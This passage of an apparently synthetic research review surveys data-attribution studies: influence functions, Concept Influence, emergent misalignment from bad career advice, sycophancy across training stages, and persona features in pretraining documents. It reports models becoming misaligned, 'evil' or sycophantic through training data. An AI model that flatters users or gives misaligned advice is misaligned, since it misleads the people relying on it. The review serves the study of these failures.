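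But the MAGIC scores describe fine-tuning on 236 documents. If those documents averaged 300 tokens (another illustrative figure), the same formula would give a dilution of about 24 million. This estimate is crude, because fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a lot, but it shows how much the answer depends on the chosen baseline. The researchers add that other sources reinforce the edits' content by repeating it. This repetition may strengthen the association between a company and animal welfare, but it also makes each edit easier to replace, as with the fifty web pages that state the same fact.

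### Scoring a trait instead of a text

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, try to solve the problem of irrelevant features by changing the target of the score. They start with a vector that represents a trait such as "evil" in the model's internal activations. Instead of asking how a training example would change the loss on a response, they ask how it would change the activation along that vector while the model processes the response:

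score = gradient of the trait's activation × inverse curvature × document gradient

Only the query gradient differs from the usual formula, so any change in the ranking comes from the new target. The test response still affects the result, because its text determines how parameter changes alter the activation. The scores are no longer in nats, so we can't compare their size with the influence scores in earlier studies.

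In one example, a fine-tuned model gives violent advice about revenge that also mentions identity verification, privacy and speech laws. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into more interpretable parts, to group the training examples by feature. Ordinary influence functions favored groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while Concept Influence favored groups about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. This is a single response, but it illustrates how a loss-based score can give more weight to the topics a response mentions than to the trait it displays.

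The new target changes the ranking considerably. For three of the four fine-tuning datasets, the correlation between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions was only 0.37 to 0.45. Retraining suggests that the new ranking is often better. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked examples from each dataset and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B again, Concept Influence lowered the model's "evil" score most reliably. For sycophancy, though, a simpler method based on activations did better on two datasets.

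The researchers also found that fine-tuning on the top 10 to 20 percent of examples can make a model more "evil" than fine-tuning on the whole dataset. They take this as evidence that a small fraction of examples can dominate. But half of each dataset was harmless, so a method that only separated harmful examples from harmless ones could produce the same result. Comparing the top examples with an equal number of randomly chosen harmful ones would show whether some harmful examples matter much more than others.

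In the same study, the top 20 percent of concepts cover 70 percent of the training examples under Concept Influence, compared with about 50 percent under ordinary influence functions. These percentages are shares of the examples that contain the concepts, not shares of influence, so they aren't top shares. Broad concepts cover more examples, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean that influence is more concentrated.

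### How evenly harmful examples contribute

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Every example in their datasets is harmful. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions.

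The researchers' query gradient gives misaligned and aligned answers opposite signs, so features common to both, such as being in English, mostly cancel out. When they calculated influence using only half of the questions, filtering gave similar results on the full set, which suggests that many of the same training examples matter across questions. For each selection of training data, they trained models with 12 combinations of initialization and data order.

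| Training data | Rate of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | about 45% |
| Without a random 20% | about 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | almost 55% |

Some training examples influence the behavior more than others, but it doesn't depend on just a few. When Paulo and colleagues divided the influence ranking into tenths and trained on each separately, the misalignment rate generally fell from the most influential tenth to the least. Training on the top tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random selection, and training on the bottom tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. They describe this as a gradient of importance rather than a sharp division between influential and unimportant examples.

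The small effect of removal doesn't prove that influence is diffuse. A random 5 percent of the data, about 295 examples, was enough to produce roughly the full misalignment rate. Removing the top 20 percent still leaves 4,720 examples, many of which can teach the model the same behavior.

The ranking also depends on the model. Rankings from different training seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. A list of the documents behind a trait in one model may therefore be a poor guide to the same trait in another.

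### Sycophancy by training stage

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it after each major training stage of three open models. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on instructions with example responses (supervised fine-tuning), then train it to favor preferred responses over rejected ones (preference alignment).

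Across three models and three benchmarks, models were on average about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning as at the end of training. Preference alignment raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's social sycophancy score rose from 52.9 percent after pretraining to 83.9 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and ended at 86.8 percent. These results show when sycophancy appears in training but don't identify the documents that cause it.

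To examine the data, the researchers found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing. Shifting the activations along this direction changed how sycophantic the responses were, though for OLMo 3 this worked mainly when the shift was away from sycophancy. They then averaged each training example's activations over its tokens, subtracted the average for all sampled training data, and projected the result onto the direction. A positive value means the text activates the direction more than the sampled data does on average.

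| Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference alignment | Fine-tuning examples per preference example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −0.069 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.077 | +0.052 | +0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −0.034 (substitute corpus) | +0.014 | +0.001 | 7 |

The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that this stage probably exposes models to the most sycophantic data, because its examples score about as high as preference examples and are far more numerous. They also say the projections don't establish a cause.

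A projection isn't influence because it describes the text's activations, not what the model learns from the text. Kowal and colleagues show what a projection leaves out by deriving it from Concept Influence:

1. Drop the curvature.
2. Drop the term that links a parameter change caused by the training example to the activation on the test response.
3. Replace the remaining gradient with the difference between the activations for the training response and for the response the model would already give.
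4. Drop the model's own response, which leaves only the projection of the training text.

After the last step, a sycophantic response the model would have given anyway can score as high as one that teaches it something new. Preference data pose another problem because a rejected response can have a high projection even though training pushes the model away from it. Yang and colleagues found that preferred responses had higher projections than rejected ones in all three models, a difference that an average over the whole preference dataset can't show.

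It also makes little sense to multiply average projections by the amount of data, because the zero point is just the average of the sampled data. Pretraining has a negative average and by far the most text, so multiplying would make it appear to strongly reduce sycophancy. But after pretraining alone, the models abandoned correct answers under pressure in 59 to 78 percent of cases, though they also gave more malformed answers than later versions.

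### Traits in pretraining data

No study appears to have averaged pretraining documents' influence on a trait over many prompts and reported a top share, an effective number of documents or a tail exponent. The retraining evidence from Kowal, Paulo and their colleagues comes from fine-tuning data, as does the attribution of refusals by Habibi and colleagues. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence functions to find and penalize training examples that promote toxicity, rather than to measure concentration.

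Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 features that could make a model misaligned, such as one for a harmful persona. The activation fell by a factor of 3 to 15 from the top 1,000 documents to the top 30,000. If these are the activations at ranks 1,000 and 30,000, the rank slopes are between about −0.32 and −0.80.

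These slopes describe activations, not influence, so we can't compare them directly with the slopes for facts and reasoning. The researchers sampled equally from 24 topics, which changes how common each kind of document is. They also took the documents from a substitute corpus, because the four models' own pretraining data aren't public.

Their fine-tuning tests show how far activation and influence can differ. Training on a feature's top 1,000 documents increased its activation for 21 of the 23 features. But Vetter and colleagues also turned documents for three of the features into prompts and responses, preserving the original content. Of the models trained on these, the most misaligned gave misaligned answers 4.6 percent of the time and incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. With synthetic responses on the same subjects, the most misaligned model gave 10.8 percent misaligned answers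 and only 5 percent incoherent ones. The format or the style of model-written text therefore matters as well as the subject.

Influence from early in training could also be hard to detect. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for several personas form within the first 0.22 percent of OLMo 3's pretraining, although they develop at different rates. Gradients from the finished model may no longer show which documents created those directions, as Chang and colleagues suggested for facts learned early.
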